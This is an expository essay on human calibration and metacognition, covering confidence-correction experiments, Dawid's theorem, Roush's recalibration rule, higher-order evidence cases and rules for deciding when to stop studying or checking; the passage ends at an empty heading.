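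Suppose a student is 70 per cent confident in an answer, and someone asks how confident they are in the 70. The student might reply that their evidence could justify either 60 or 80 per cent, and that they think the two equally likely. The average of 60 and 80 is 70, so the student's number already takes this doubt into account, and they should accept the same bets on the answer as a student who is certain that 70 is right. The doubt may affect whether it is worth looking for more evidence, but it gives no reason to report a different number now.

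This argument applies only if the probability includes all of the person's doubts. A rating of "high" does not, and neither does a number given in a hurry. In those cases a second question can reveal more information, as it may have in the experiments above.

A belief about one's calibration curve is different because it concerns many answers. A record of those answers can support or refute a belief such as "When I say 90 per cent, I am right about 70 per cent of the time", and people can be more or less sure of it. Student A, from the earlier example, was right on 35 of the 50 answers given at 90 per cent confidence. That record is compatible with a long-run share of right answers from about 56 to 81 per cent, so A has good reason to be unsure how far to lower those ratings.

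This uncertainty makes no difference for one answer, but it matters over many. Suppose two students each have 70 per cent confidence in every one of their 100 answers. The first is certain that each answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, and should expect between about 61 and 79 right answers. The second thinks the chance is equally likely to be 60 per cent for all the answers or 80 per cent for all of them. This student should expect a total near 60 or near 80, and a total of exactly 70 would be rather unlikely.

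A person can also know their calibration curve without knowing which of their ratings to distrust. Student A could learn that the 90s should have been 70s without knowing which of those 50 answers were wrong. An observer who is 10 points too confident in every answer can still tell which of two answers deserves more confidence. The experiments of Recht, Zheng, and Sherman and Seth tested whether people could tell better ratings from worse ones. Participants did not have to estimate how often they were right when highly confident, so the experiments cannot show whether people know their own calibration curves.

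### Correcting a set of ratings

If people can tell which of their confidence ratings are poor, they should be able to improve them. Buratti and Allwood (2012), in *Improved realism of confidence for an episodic memory event*, showed 200 people a short video of a bag theft. Participants then had a ten-minute lesson on what it means for confidence to match accuracy. They answered 40 questions about the video, such as the colour of the woman's scarf, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 per cent. They then changed the ratings they thought were least accurate, without changing their answers. In each group, the person with the most accurate ratings at the end won a cinema ticket.

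One of the three groups only rated their confidence when they first answered. Another also rated how easily each answer had come to mind. The third also said whether they remembered seeing the detail, just knew the answer, or were guessing.

Participants changed about 13 ratings each and lowered their confidence on average, which brought it slightly closer to their accuracy. The change accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in the size of people's bias and 1 per cent of the variation in calibration error. When Buratti and Allwood looked at the groups separately, only the group with no extra question had reliably improved. Its ratings had been the least accurate at first, but after the changes they were no longer less accurate than those of the other two groups. Buratti and Allwood suggest that the extra questions may have made people more careful the first time, which left less to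 correct.

No participant lowered every rating by the same amount, so the experiment did not directly test whether choosing which ratings to lower helped. The choice cannot have mattered for bias, though, because bias depends only on a person's average confidence. On average, participants changed the ratings of 7.8 wrong answers, lowering them by 21 points, and of 5.1 right answers, lowering them by 7.5 points, which is equivalent to taking 5 points off all 40 ratings. A uniform cut with the same total would have changed each person's bias by exactly the same amount, provided no rating fell below zero.

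Participants lowered their confidence much more when the answer was wrong, whereas a uniform cut would not have helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. A rough calculation suggests that this was a real advantage. In the group that rated ease, the ratings people chose to change had averaged 53 per cent. If each had started there and fallen by the average amount for a right or wrong answer, the Brier score over all 40 answers would have improved by about 0.025. About 40 per cent of the answers with changed ratings were right, so those ratings had been about 13 points too high. The other ratings were more accurate, so overall bias was probably smaller, and no uniform cut could then have improved the score by as much as 0.02. However, the real changes varied from answer to answer, which could have removed much of the advantage.

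It is less clear that participants achieved this by judging their ratings. They mostly changed the ratings of answers they were already less sure of. In the group that rated ease, the ratings people changed averaged 53 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for those they left alone. Less confident answers are more often wrong, so lowering their ratings further will mostly affect wrong answers. In the group that described their memories, people changed 52 per cent of the ratings for answers they "just knew", compared with 20 per cent for details they remembered seeing. This was a good choice, since the ratings for answers people just knew were the least accurate. But people could also have thought again about a vague memory and become less sure of the answer.

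Buratti and Allwood argue that participants could identify their worst ratings, because the ratings they changed had been less accurate than those they left alone. Part of that difference would arise by chance, because averages over smaller sets of answers vary more. A perfectly calibrated person who rated every answer at 70 per cent would typically be over- or underconfident by about 10 percentage points over 13 answers, but by only about 7 over the remaining 27. Buratti and Allwood also doubt that rating the answers twice was enough to cause the improvement, since an earlier study found that repeating the whole task had very small effects. But their own effect was also small, so the earlier result does not rule out repetition as the cause.

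Other experiments in Buratti (2013), a doctoral thesis called *Meta-metacognition*, had mixed results. In one, people had to exclude the 15 answers whose confidence ratings they thought least accurate. The remaining ratings were more accurate as a set for people who had recalled their answers, but less accurate for those who had chosen between two options. In another, people again improved their confidence ratings for memories of an event by changing them, but advice and a further attempt brought no further improvement. With general knowledge questions, people improved their ratings only for answers that were right. Koriat's work suggests a possible reason. Someone who wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably think of the same considerations when they return to the question, and so find little reason to lower their confidence.

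## What a rational agent should do with evidence of its own unreliability

Student A, from the earlier examples, was right on 70 per cent of the answers A gave at 90 per cent confidence. The obvious advice is for A to recalibrate by saying 70 the next time an answer feels like a 90. This advice is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian theory of rational belief. On that theory, a rational agent's probabilities are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. When the agent learns something, it conditionalises, which means it adopts the probability it had already given a claim on the supposition that the new information was true.

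### A coherent forecaster and her record

Dawid imagined a weather forecaster who states a median each evening for the next day's top temperature in Denver, meaning the figure she thinks the temperature is as likely to exceed as not. She always knows how her earlier forecasts turned out. If 80 per cent of the temperatures over many days came out above her medians, anyone else would conclude that she guesses too low.

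If she is coherent, she can't agree. She gave each day's temperature a 50 per cent chance of exceeding the median, knowing which earlier temperatures had exceeded theirs, so by her own probabilities the record is like a series of tosses of a fair coin. The chance of 80 or more heads in 100 tosses is less than one in a billion, but she must still put the result down to luck and give even odds that tomorrow's temperature will exceed its median.

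Someone who writes down medians for the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and the population of the USSR, without seeing any answers, can suspect that their guesses will tend to err in the same direction. If most of the answers they then see are above their medians, they can coherently raise the remaining medians. The weather forecaster, who gets feedback as she goes, can't coherently make this kind of correction, because each of her medians already takes account of whatever she thinks she can learn from her past errors.

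Dawid's theorem extends this to forecasts of any probability. Choose a set of days by any method, as long as the decision to include a day uses only what the forecaster knew the evening before. The set might be the days on which she gives rain a chance of about 30 per cent, or the days that follow a wet day. Among the first *k* days, let *p*ₖ be the share of chosen days on which it rained and *π*ₖ her average forecast for those days. If the set goes on growing for ever, then by her own probabilities it is certain that

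*p*ₖ − *π*ₖ → 0.

This is because each error, the result minus the forecast, has an expected value of zero given what she knew at the time. The errors therefore average out, like a player's winnings in a fair game.

She can be certain of this and still be wrong. In one of Dawid's examples, a forecaster assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, regardless of the day before, and estimates that chance from the share of wet days so far. Suppose half of all days are wet, but it rains on 70 per cent of the days that follow a wet one. Her forecasts settle near 50 per cent and look well calibrated overall, but after wet days they are 20 points too low. She will never correct this, because she ruled out such patterns at the start. A forecaster who had given them some probability would have learned the pattern. A coherent agent can learn from the kinds of error it allowed for in advance,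 so a long record of 80 per cent above the median must come from luck or from an error the forecaster did not allow for.

Recalibrating would not restore her coherence. If it rains on only 20 per cent of the days when she says 30 per cent, she might decide to say 20 instead. Dawid asks how she can give the same event two probabilities. She had already seen her record when she arrived at 30, so she can't explain the change to 20 by saying that she has now seen it.

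Dawid responded by doubting the theory. He thought that poor calibration might well happen, so a sensible agent should not give it zero probability. He suggested that a forecaster treat her own probabilities as she would a statistical system for diagnosing patients, relying on them while they seem to work and changing them when the results clearly go against them. He admitted that this was incoherent, that he could see no clear principles for doing it, and that it was not guaranteed to improve her forecasts.

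In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane defended coherence. He found nothing unreasonable in expecting to be well calibrated in the infinitely distant future. He also pointed out that the theorem assumes a forecaster who has foreseen every possible observation and discovery and decided in advance how to respond to each, which no human being could do. The theorem therefore limits what a perfectly coherent agent can believe about its own calibration, and applies less directly to a student who says "90 per cent" because an answer feels right.

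### Belot's charge of immodesty

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, makes a related charge about truth instead of calibration. Suppose an agent sees an endless series of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the series eventually settles on one digit forever. However many digits it has seen, either answer could still be right. Suppose also that the agent is open-minded, meaning that whatever it has seen so far, some further digits would bring its probability for "yes" to at least a half and others would bring it below a half. A trickster could then show it digits until it leaned towards "yes", then digits until it leaned towards "no", and so on without end.

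Belot proves that series on which such an agent never settles are typical, in a sense mathematicians use to compare infinite sets, yet the agent gives zero probability to meeting one. He objects that Bayesian theory requires this arrogance. A Bayesian might question the word "typical", because a set can be large in this sense and still have zero probability under many reasonable probability assignments.

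Elga replied in 2016 that the charge fails against Bayesians who reject countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Suppose an agent gives a probability of one half to a series being all 0s and one half to it containing a single 1, but zero to the 1 being in any particular place. The rule forbids this because the zero probabilities do not add up to a half. Without the rule, the agent can see any number of 0s and still think the two hypotheses equally likely, because it gave zero probability to the 1 appearing by then. If the series is all 0s, the agent will never get closer to the truth, and it gives this an even chance from the start.

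*Deceptive credences* (2021) argues that an agent who gives up countable additivity and adopts the modest probabilities Elga proposed can become certain of a false hypothesis. Giving up the rule is also unlikely to help Dawid's forecaster. Dawid believed that his conclusion would survive without it, and his argument about medians needs only a finite number of days.

### Why self-doubt looks incoherent

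The same difficulty arises for a single belief. Let *q* be some claim and P(*q*) the agent's confidence in it. Many philosophers have accepted the principle

P(*q* given P(*q*) = *x*) = *x*.

The agent's confidence in *q*, supposing that its confidence in *q* is *x*, should be *x*. A coherent agent that knows for certain what its confidence is must meet this condition, because the supposition adds no information. This holds even if the agent doubts its own judgement, though such doubt seems to call for confidence lower than *x*.

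The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, by the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush, describes how little a confident agent can consistently doubt its own judgement. Suppose a doctor is more than 99 per cent sure of a diagnosis and knows that she is. She can't consistently think there is a 5 per cent chance that she is this sure and mistaken, because she is mistaken only if the diagnosis is false, and she gives that a chance of less than 1 per cent.

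Now suppose someone reminds the doctor that she has not slept for 36 hours. Egan and Elga argue that a person in this position should become less confident without ever believing that her present judgement is bad. Roush objects that the doctor then has no reason to become less confident. To stay coherent, she must either change her mind for no reason or ignore her lack of sleep.

### Roush's way out

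In *Second Guessing* (2009), Roush argues that the principle holds only when the agent knows nothing else relevant to how far it should trust its confidence. Her example is an eyewitness who is 95 per cent sure that John is the murderer and then learns from psychologists' findings that confident eyewitnesses are often wrong. The witness's confidence is not by itself a reason to change that confidence, but it may be one when combined with those findings.

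Roush treats the calibration curve as an objective probability, PR, which the agent can investigate and be unsure about like any other fact. She then relies on the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle. For example, if someone knows that the objective chance of rain is 70 per cent and knows nothing else relevant, they should be 70 per cent confident that it will rain.

1. The agent's confidence in *q* is *x*.
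2. When the agent's confidence in *q* is *x*, the objective probability of *q* is *y*.
3. So the objective probability of *q* is *y*.
4. So, by the Principal Principle, the agent should have confidence *y*.

An agent that is 90 per cent confident, but knows it is right only 70 per cent of the time when it is that confident, should lower its confidence to 70 per cent, and one that learns it is underconfident should raise its confidence. The correction is the same whatever caused the miscalibration, so it still applies if, as Dorst argues, a poor record need not be a sign of irrationality.

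Agents rarely know their calibration curves exactly. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, extends the rule by averaging over the possibilities. If the agent that is 90 per cent confident thinks it equally likely that its reliability at that level is 70 per cent and that it is 90 per cent, its new confidence should be

½ × 70% + ½ × 90% = 80%.

Roush drops the assumption that a rational agent is perfectly certain how confident it is, so that an agent who doubts itself can still be coherent. She argues that what a person believes is an empirical fact, like the number of people who have swine flu, and that rationality doesn't require perfect knowledge of either. She holds that the slightest uncertainty about one's own confidence is enough to make even severe self-doubt coherent.

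That is true of the probability axioms alone, but an agent that accepts her rule still cannot stay at 90. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that its confidence is 90 per cent and that its reliability at that level is 70. If it follows the rule, its confidence in *q* can be at most 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 = 0.703. The rule is easier to understand as a change over time, which is the form of Roush's formula for changing one's mind. The agent has a confidence of 90 before it considers its reliability and 70 afterwards. It treats the first figure as a reading from an instrument it knows is inaccurate.

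Interpreted this way, the rule answers only part of Dawid's problem. His forecaster had already considered her record when she gave her forecast, so she had no first reading to correct. Student A's 90s were a first reading, based on how the answers felt, so A can lower them to 70s without holding two considered opinions about the same answer. But if A is coherent from then on, Dawid's theorem applies to the 70s, and A will be certain that they will be accurate in the long run. If they prove inaccurate in a way A did not allow for, A will have to step outside the theory, as Dawid recommended.

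### How far the pilot's confidence should fall

Philosophers use the term higher-order evidence for evidence about how well someone has judged their evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the standard example. Aisha is flying an unpressurised plane and works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her evidence does make this about 99 per cent likely. She then notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while leaving them feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time. If she goes by that figure, her confidence should fall to 50 per cent.

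Roush works through a case in which the pilot knows less. The pilot thinks there is an even chance that she is impaired, and has no idea in which direction she would err if she were. If she is not impaired, her 99 per cent confidence is right. If she is, Roush assumes that the right figure could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, with an average of 50. Her new confidence should therefore be 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 50%, or 74.5 per cent. This result depends heavily on the assumption about impaired pilots. If they were still right 80 per cent of the time when they felt this sure, it would be 89.5 per cent.

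Both answers assume that Aisha should become less confident, which some philosophers deny. Her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. A colleague on the ground who did the same calculation from the same readings would have no reason to doubt the result. And if Aisha has reasoned well, heeding the warning will lead her away from the truth.

### Anton and Ana

Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence* (2015), use a pair of doctors to test the main positions. Anton must decide whether a patient needs dose A or dose B of a painkiller. The medical evidence favours B, and he correctly concludes that B is right. Then the hospital chef confesses to putting mind-altering mushrooms in Anton's breakfast, and says that doctors who have eaten them pick the right dose only 60 per cent of the time. The mushrooms were in fact ordinary, but neither Anton nor the chef knows this.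 Ana has the same evidence and gets the same warning, but she has misread the evidence and concluded that A is right.

On a steadfast view, the warning should change nothing. The evidence still favours B, so both doctors should be confident of B and confident that the evidence supports it. A related position, level-splitting, is that they should be confident of B but doubt that their evidence supports it.

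Guess calibration, a rule that Roger White discussed in 2009, requires a person's confidence in their conclusion to equal the reliability they would have expected of themselves before reasoning about the question. Anton should therefore be 60 per cent confident of B, and Ana 60 per cent confident of A.

Sliwa and Horowitz find this too generous to Ana, because it makes her as rational as Anton even though she misread the evidence. They propose evidential calibration instead. When the evidence favours a claim over its opposite, a person's confidence in that claim should equal the expected reliability of their educated guess that it is true. Anton should still be 60 per cent confident of B, and so should Ana.

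But Ana does not know that the evidence favours B, so if she tries to follow evidential calibration, she will end up 60 per cent confident of A. Roush makes this objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It also applies to steadfast views, because if Ana tries to believe what her evidence supports, she will stay sure of A.

To see how much this matters, suppose 100 doctors get the same true warning about the mushrooms. Each is 95 per cent sure of their chosen dose, and 60 of them are right. Suppose also that the evidence, properly read, always supports 95 per cent confidence in the right dose. The table gives the doctors' average Brier score (lower is better), first if they all do what the rule requires and then if each applies the rule as well as they can, relying on their own reading of the evidence.

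| | What Ana should believe | Score if every doctor complies | Score if every doctor tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steadfast view** | 95% confident of B | 0.0025 | 0.3625 |
| **Guess calibration** | 60% confident of A | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| **Evidential calibration** | 60% confident of B | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The steadfast view is by far the best if everyone complies with it, but by far the worst if they only try to comply. The mushrooms would pose no risk to doctors who could be sure of complying, so the last column is the better guide to what someone in Ana's position should do. The two calibration rules do equally well in that column.

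Evidential calibration and guess calibration differ in how they grade the result. Sliwa and Horowitz are right that Ana has made a mistake somewhere, but a defender of guess calibration can agree. David Christensen, who defends lowering one's confidence in such cases, replies that such a rule covers only the response to one piece of evidence. A person who made a mistake at an earlier step does not become fully rational by responding well to the warning. This seems a good reply. Evidential calibration is then a standard for judging all of someone's reasoning, while guess calibration is advice for a person who can't tell whether they are Anton or Ana.

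Both rules ignore how strong the evidence is. Anton ends up 60 per cent confident in B whether the evidence supports it to 70 per cent or 99. Sliwa and Horowitz defend this by pointing out that doubts about one's reasoning undermine belief in a complex mathematical proof as easily as other beliefs, even though a proof supports its conclusion as strongly as anything can. Roush's rule is more flexible because it starts from the agent's original confidence. Suppose half the drugged doctors feel 99 per cent sure and are right 70 per cent of the time, while the other half feel 70 per cent sure and are right 50 per cent of the time. Overall they are right 60 per cent of the time, but a doctor who felt 99 per cent sure should lower that to 70. How much the strength of the evidence should count then depends on whether the doctors' confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones, which researchers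 can measure.

Evidential calibration also has the odd result that Anton expects his confidence in B to be about 8 points higher than the rule requires. He is 60 per cent confident of B. He thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the evidence favours B, which would require 60 per cent confidence, and a 40 per cent chance that it favours A, which would require only 40 per cent. The average is 52 per cent. Sliwa and Horowitz accept this result. Moving to 52 would not help Anton, since doctors in his position are right 60 per cent of the time.

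### Agents that certify themselves

A steadfast Anton might reason that the mushrooms can't have affected him, since he chose B and the evidence supports B. He would be right, but Ana could say the same about A with equal conviction, and both would be relying on the judgement they are trying to check.

Level-splitting leads to a slower version of the same mistake. Suppose Anton works out doses for 20 patients and is confident of each answer, while still believing that doctors who have eaten the same mushrooms as him are right only 60 per cent of the time. He then counts all 20 of his answers as right. The chance of getting all 20 right at 60 per cent reliability is about one in 27,000, so he concludes that the mushrooms did not affect him. But he has only his own judgement that the answers were right, since no patient has recovered and no colleague has checked his figures.

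Either calibration rule prevents this. Anton would be only 60 per cent confident of each dose, so he would expect about 12 of the 20 to be right. That matches what the warning led him to expect, so it gives him no reason to think he is immune. In general, an agent that scores its answers by its own confidence only gets back its average confidence. To learn whether that confidence is justified, it needs results that it did not produce itself.

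The rules are less clear for an agent with no information about its reliability. Sliwa and Horowitz allow such an agent to rely on its reasoning until it has some reason for doubt, which means it may be as confident as someone with a long record of success. They admit that this looks odd. But people can't establish that their reasoning is reliable before they use it, because establishing that requires reasoning.

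### Where the checking stops

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who defends level-splitting, doubts that any consistent set of rules could settle when people should defer to evidence of their own unreliability. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of her argument, people might follow a rule of believing what the evidence supports, except when they have reason to think their reasoning is impaired. But they could also have reason to think they had misapplied the exception, so it would need its own exception. Ranking the rules does not help, because people could also doubt whether they had ranked them correctly.

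One way to stop this is to adopt an enormous rule that lists the right response to every possible situation. Lasonen-Aarnio objects that nobody could grasp such a rule, and that it would itself have to be immune to doubt. If some rule must be immune, she asks, why not the original rule to believe what the evidence supports?

Her argument is good evidence that some rule must be exempt, but it does not settle which. Aisha has specific evidence against her fuel calculation and may have none against the rule that people short of oxygen should trust their calculations less. That is a reason to rely on the rule and doubt the calculation. If the evidence pointed the other way, she should do the reverse.

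Recalibrating can lead to a similar regress. Suppose Student A lowers their confidence in an answer from 90 per cent to 70, then remembers being overconfident at 70 as well. If A is right 55 per cent of the time when 70 per cent confident, and half the time when 55 per cent confident, A might go down to 55 and then to 50, and end up with no opinion. Roush cites research showing that people who chronically doubt their judgement tend to be indecisive and to put things off.

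Roush explains that the 55 per cent figure doesn't apply here, because it comes from answers in which A's initial confidence was 70 per cent. A's initial confidence in this answer was 90 per cent, and A has already corrected it to 70. To correct it again, A needs to know how often answers that started at 90 and moved to 70 turned out to be right, and A has fewer of those to go on. Even the 50 answers A gave at 90 per cent confidence left a range of about 25 points for A's true reliability. If A had previously corrected ten such answers to 70 and seven were right, the range would run from about 40 to 89 per cent, and the best estimate would still be 70. Roush advises stopping when there is no further evidence about oneself to take into account, which she suspects usually happens after one step.

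A can stop when the evidence runs out, but the last judgement may still be wrong. A could have misread the record, chosen the wrong answers to compare or made an arithmetic mistake. A friend could check the work, but every check depends on something A has not checked, in this case A's judgement about the friend.

Whether this matters depends on what people need before they may trust their own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Christensen and Katia Vavova distinguish two requirements. The first is that people give up a belief unless they have independent reason to trust the judgement behind it. This leads to doubt about nearly everything, because the independent reasons eventually run out. The second is that people give up a belief only if they have independent reason to think they are mistaken. Anton's warning gives him such a reason to doubt his choice of dose,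 but no reason to doubt that 60 per cent is more than half or that he heard the chef correctly.

The hardest case is a warning that covers all of a person's reasoning, including the reasoning needed to respond to it. If Anton believes such a warning, he has to doubt the thinking that led him to lower his confidence, and then the thinking behind that doubt. Sliwa and Horowitz find no stable answer for him. They leave open whether anyone could have such evidence, and whether rationality would require any particular response to it.

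## How self-assessment decides when to stop and what to work on

A person who has corrected their confidence as far as the evidence allows still has to act on it. Student A, with half an hour of a test left, must decide whether to keep checking answers and which ones to check. The decision depends on both A's confidence and the rule A uses to turn confidence into action. A mistaken self-assessment can therefore do a lot of damage or none, depending on the rule.

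### Working to a target

The simplest rule is to set a target and work until you believe you have reached it. Nelson and Narens described this rule for studying. Psychologists call it discrepancy reduction because the work reduces the gap between the target and the level the person thinks they have reached. It explains why people usually spend the most time on the items they find hardest, since those take longest to bring up to any given level. Fiedler, Ackerman and Scarampi add in *Metacognition* that people raise the target when they badly want to succeed and lower it under time pressure.

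Someone who works until they reach a target stops too early if they overrate their progress. Fiedler and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which Ackerman and Goldsmith had people study the same texts on paper or on a screen. The screen readers believed they were learning faster, so they stopped sooner. But they learned at the same rate as the paper readers and did worse on the test.

The rule also fails to explain why people give up on items they cannot learn. It predicts that they would study these items for ever, because they would never reach the target. Metcalfe and Kornell (2005) call this the "labor in vain" paradox in *A Region of Proximal Learning model of study time allocation*. People are also usually less confident in the answers that took them longer, whereas the rule predicts that someone with a target of 80 per cent would finish almost every problem about 80 per cent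 confident, however long it took.

### A target that falls with time

Ackerman (2013), in *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, proposed that people lower their target level of confidence as they work. They accept a quick answer only if they are very sure of it, but after a long effort they settle for one they would have rejected at the start. Ackerman's fuller 2014 version of the model adds a time limit, after which people stop regardless of their confidence.

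In the first of the 2013 experiments, 44 students looked for a word that goes with three others, such as "apple" for "pine", "crab" and "sauce". They rated their confidence three seconds into each problem and every 15 seconds after that. Their confidence rose as they worked, but they finished least confident on the problems that took longest. On the second-quickest quarter of their problems, students in one group kept working when their confidence averaged 33 per cent after a few seconds, but on the slowest quarter they submitted answers at that same average confidence.

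Half the students had the option to answer "don't know", and 19 of those 22 did so at least once, but they still submitted many doubtful answers. Ackerman infers that they had come to accept answers they had little confidence in. They may also have had nothing to lose by guessing, since the description of the experiment mentions no penalty for wrong answers.

In *It's Time to Opt Out*, Ackerman (2026) had 42 students solve verbal analogies such as "chick is to hen as calf is to what?" They gained two points for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one, but could avoid the risk by clicking "I don't know" after giving an answer and a confidence rating. The students were still less confident in the submitted answers that had taken them longer, with an average correlation of −0.37 between time and confidence. The correlations were −0.29 and −0.40 in two groups of 50 people recruited online,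 who could earn a small bonus. Free guessing therefore can't fully explain why people submit slow answers with less confidence.

The 2026 paper adds the rule that people give up when their confidence falls below a fixed floor, no matter how long they have spent. The students' confidence in the answers they abandoned averaged 30 per cent and had no reliable connection with time spent. Each student abandoned only three or four answers, so this experiment alone could have missed a modest change in the floor over time, but Ackerman reports the same result across three experiments with 596 people.

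On average, the students were right to abandon these answers. Because a right answer gained as much as a wrong one lost, an answer was worth submitting only if it was more likely right than wrong, and only 30 per cent of the abandoned answers were right. But quitting didn't save the students time, since they took about 32 seconds to abandon an answer and 30 to submit one. The online groups took considerably longer to abandon an answer than to submit one.

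### Weighing the gain from more work

A person could also ignore the level they have reached and estimate what more work would add. They continue while they expect the next stretch of work to add more than the time and effort are worth, and stop when they expect it to add less. Economists reason this way about most activities with diminishing returns. Computer scientists use the same idea to decide how long a program should keep improving an answer it could already give. They define the value of further computation as the improvement they expect from it minus the loss from the extra time it takes.

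Suppose an agent's chance of success after *t* hours of work is

1 − 0.5*e*^(−*t*),

so that it starts at 50 per cent, reaches 82 per cent after an hour and 93 per cent after two. Success is worth 100 and each hour costs 10. If the agent stops at time *t*, it can expect a net return of

100 − 50*e*^(−*t*) − 10*t*.

After *t* hours, further work adds value at a rate of 50*e*^(−*t*) an hour. This rate falls to the hourly cost of 10 after 1.61 hours, when the chance of success is 90 per cent and the net return is 73.9. An agent that judges its performance accurately does equally well by comparing gains with costs or by working to a target of 90 per cent, because 90 per cent happens to be the best target for this task.

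The rules give different results when the agent misjudges itself. The table shows when the agent stops under each rule and its expected net return. The falling target starts at 98 per cent and drops by 5 percentage points an hour, a schedule that also suits an accurate agent.

| How the agent judges itself | 90% target | Falling target | Gain against cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurately** | 1.61 hours, 73.9 | 1.61 hours, 73.9 | 1.61 hours, 73.9 |
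| **Overrates its success by 10 points at every moment** | 0.92 hours, 70.8 | 1.06 hours, 72.1 | 1.61 hours, 73.9 |
| **Underrates its success by 10 points at every moment** | Never stops | 2.46 hours, 71.1 | 1.61 hours, 73.9 |
| **Notices only half its progress** | Never stops | 4.65 hours, 53.0 | 0.92 hours, 70.8 |

An agent that overestimates its chance of success by 10 percentage points, and stops when its estimate reaches 90 per cent, stops when its real chance is 80 per cent. If it instead decides whether to continue by estimating how much more work would raise its chance of success, the error cancels out, because the overestimate is the same before and after the work.

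The agent in the last row correctly believes that it starts at 50 per cent, but its estimate then rises half as fast as its real chance of success. If it works until its estimate reaches the fixed target, it keeps working because the estimate never gets there. If it weighs gains instead, it stops too early because it thinks more work is half as useful as it really is. To predict whether an underconfident person will work too much or too little, we therefore also need to know which rule they follow.

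The overconfident agent with a fixed target stops early and does 43 per cent less work than it should, but it loses only about 4 per cent of its net return, because an extra hour of work near the best stopping time adds little to that return. Never stopping is far worse, but a falling target prevents this because it eventually reaches the level of even a very pessimistic estimate.

Weighing gains also offers another explanation for Ackerman's results. Suppose the agent judges itself accurately but improves faster on some tasks than on others. On a task where it improves twice as fast as in the example, it should stop after 1.15 hours with a 95 per cent chance of success. At half the speed in the example, it should stop after 1.83 hours with an 80 per cent chance. Over this range, harder tasks take longer and end with lower confidence, as they did for Ackerman's students, even though the agent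 has no target. At a quarter of the speed in the example, it should give up after 0.89 hours with a 60 per cent chance, and at a fifth it should not start.

An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by varying how long people have already spent on a problem without changing how much they expect to improve. If people lower their target over time, those who have spent longer would accept a weaker answer, but if they weigh expected gains, the time already spent would make no difference.

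Weighing gains can fail because progress isn't always steady. Suppose a person will make no visible progress on a puzzle for an hour and then have an 80 per cent chance of solving it. If they consider only the next ten minutes, they will give up at once, although an hour's work would return 80 for a cost of 10. To avoid this, they have to look further ahead, where their estimates of gains may be little better than guesses.

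### How much to check, and where

Overconfidence did not harm the agent in the table because it expected to be equally overconfident after more work. But overconfidence does harm Student A when rechecking a test. A expects an answer to be right after checking it, so if A overrates the answer now, checking it seems less useful than it is.

Suppose that checking an answer always reveals a mistake if there is one, and is worth the effort if the answer has more than a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. Student A checks the 50 answers that A is 60 per cent sure of and finds 25 mistakes. A then stops, believing that only 10 per cent of the other 50 are wrong. But 15 of them, or 30 per cent, are wrong, so they were worth checking too. Student B is 60 per cent sure of every answer, so B checks all 100 and finds all 40 mistakes.

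If each has time to check only 50 answers, A finds 25 mistakes and B finds about 20. Bias affects how many answers a student checks, and discrimination affects which ones. A student who is short of time benefits more from discrimination, while one with plenty of time may lose more through overconfidence.

### Studying what is nearly learned

Metcalfe and Kornell propose that learners roughly follow the rule of weighing gains. In their model, people set aside whatever they think they already know, start with the items they have nearly learned, and leave the hardest until last. They work on each item until they no longer feel they are learning, either because they know it or because they are making no progress. They can return to it later, when another attempt might go better.

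A 1994 experiment by Nelson and colleagues is good evidence that people leave out what they already know when they choose what to restudy, but it is weak evidence about which of the remaining items they prefer. It was one of the earlier experiments that seemed to show a preference for the hardest items. Students chose half of a list to restudy, and judging an item poorly learned correlated almost perfectly with choosing it. But as Metcalfe and Kornell point out, the students already knew over 45 per cent of the items, so choosing half the list let them take nearly everything they did not know.

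Metcalfe and Kornell had students rate how well they knew Spanish vocabulary words, tested them, and then let each student choose half of their missed words to study. The words they chose had an average rating of 37 out of 100, compared with 25 for the words they turned down. In another experiment, 28 students had 45 seconds to study any of nine words, with the easy, medium and difficult words in separate columns. Their first three choices were nearly all easy words, and their next three were mostly medium ones.

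This makes sense when time is short. A student with ten minutes left should learn five words that take two minutes each rather than one word that takes all ten. With a whole evening free, the student could learn all six. Kornell and Bjork (2007) likewise stress that what people choose to study depends heavily on whether they aim to master everything or only part of it.

Metcalfe and Kornell also asked 19 students to rate how well they knew each word when they stopped studying it. The ratings were spread over the whole scale, whereas studying every word to a fixed level would have produced similar ratings. The students spent little time on words they rated very low or very high, and more on those in between. An agent that weighed the gains from further work would also stop early on tasks that were very easy or nearly hopeless.

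Their more direct evidence is less convincing. Students who studied a word longer reported a greater improvement in how well they knew it (a correlation of 0.40). Metcalfe and Kornell take this to mean that people keep studying while they feel they are learning. But people usually learn more the longer they study, so the correlation would probably appear whatever made them stop. A better test would measure progress repeatedly during study and check whether people stop when it slows.

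Metcalfe and Kornell note that their model describes what people do, and that nobody yet knew whether doing so helps them learn. They cite some encouraging evidence from a 1972 experiment by Atkinson, in which students learned the most when a computer gave them only the words they had nearly learned. However, the computer chose words based on the students' earlier answers, and a learner who relies on a feeling of progress may choose less well.

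That feeling can be predictably wrong. Kirk-Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Perceiving effort as poor learning*, had people try two study methods, such as testing themselves and rereading, and then choose one for future use. People who found a method more effortful tended to think they learned less from it, and so were less likely to choose it. In the only one of their studies that compared long-term retention, people who chose the more effortful method remembered more. Like the agent that notices only half its progress, learners who take effort as a sign of failure give up on a method that is working.

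### Whether people act on what they believe

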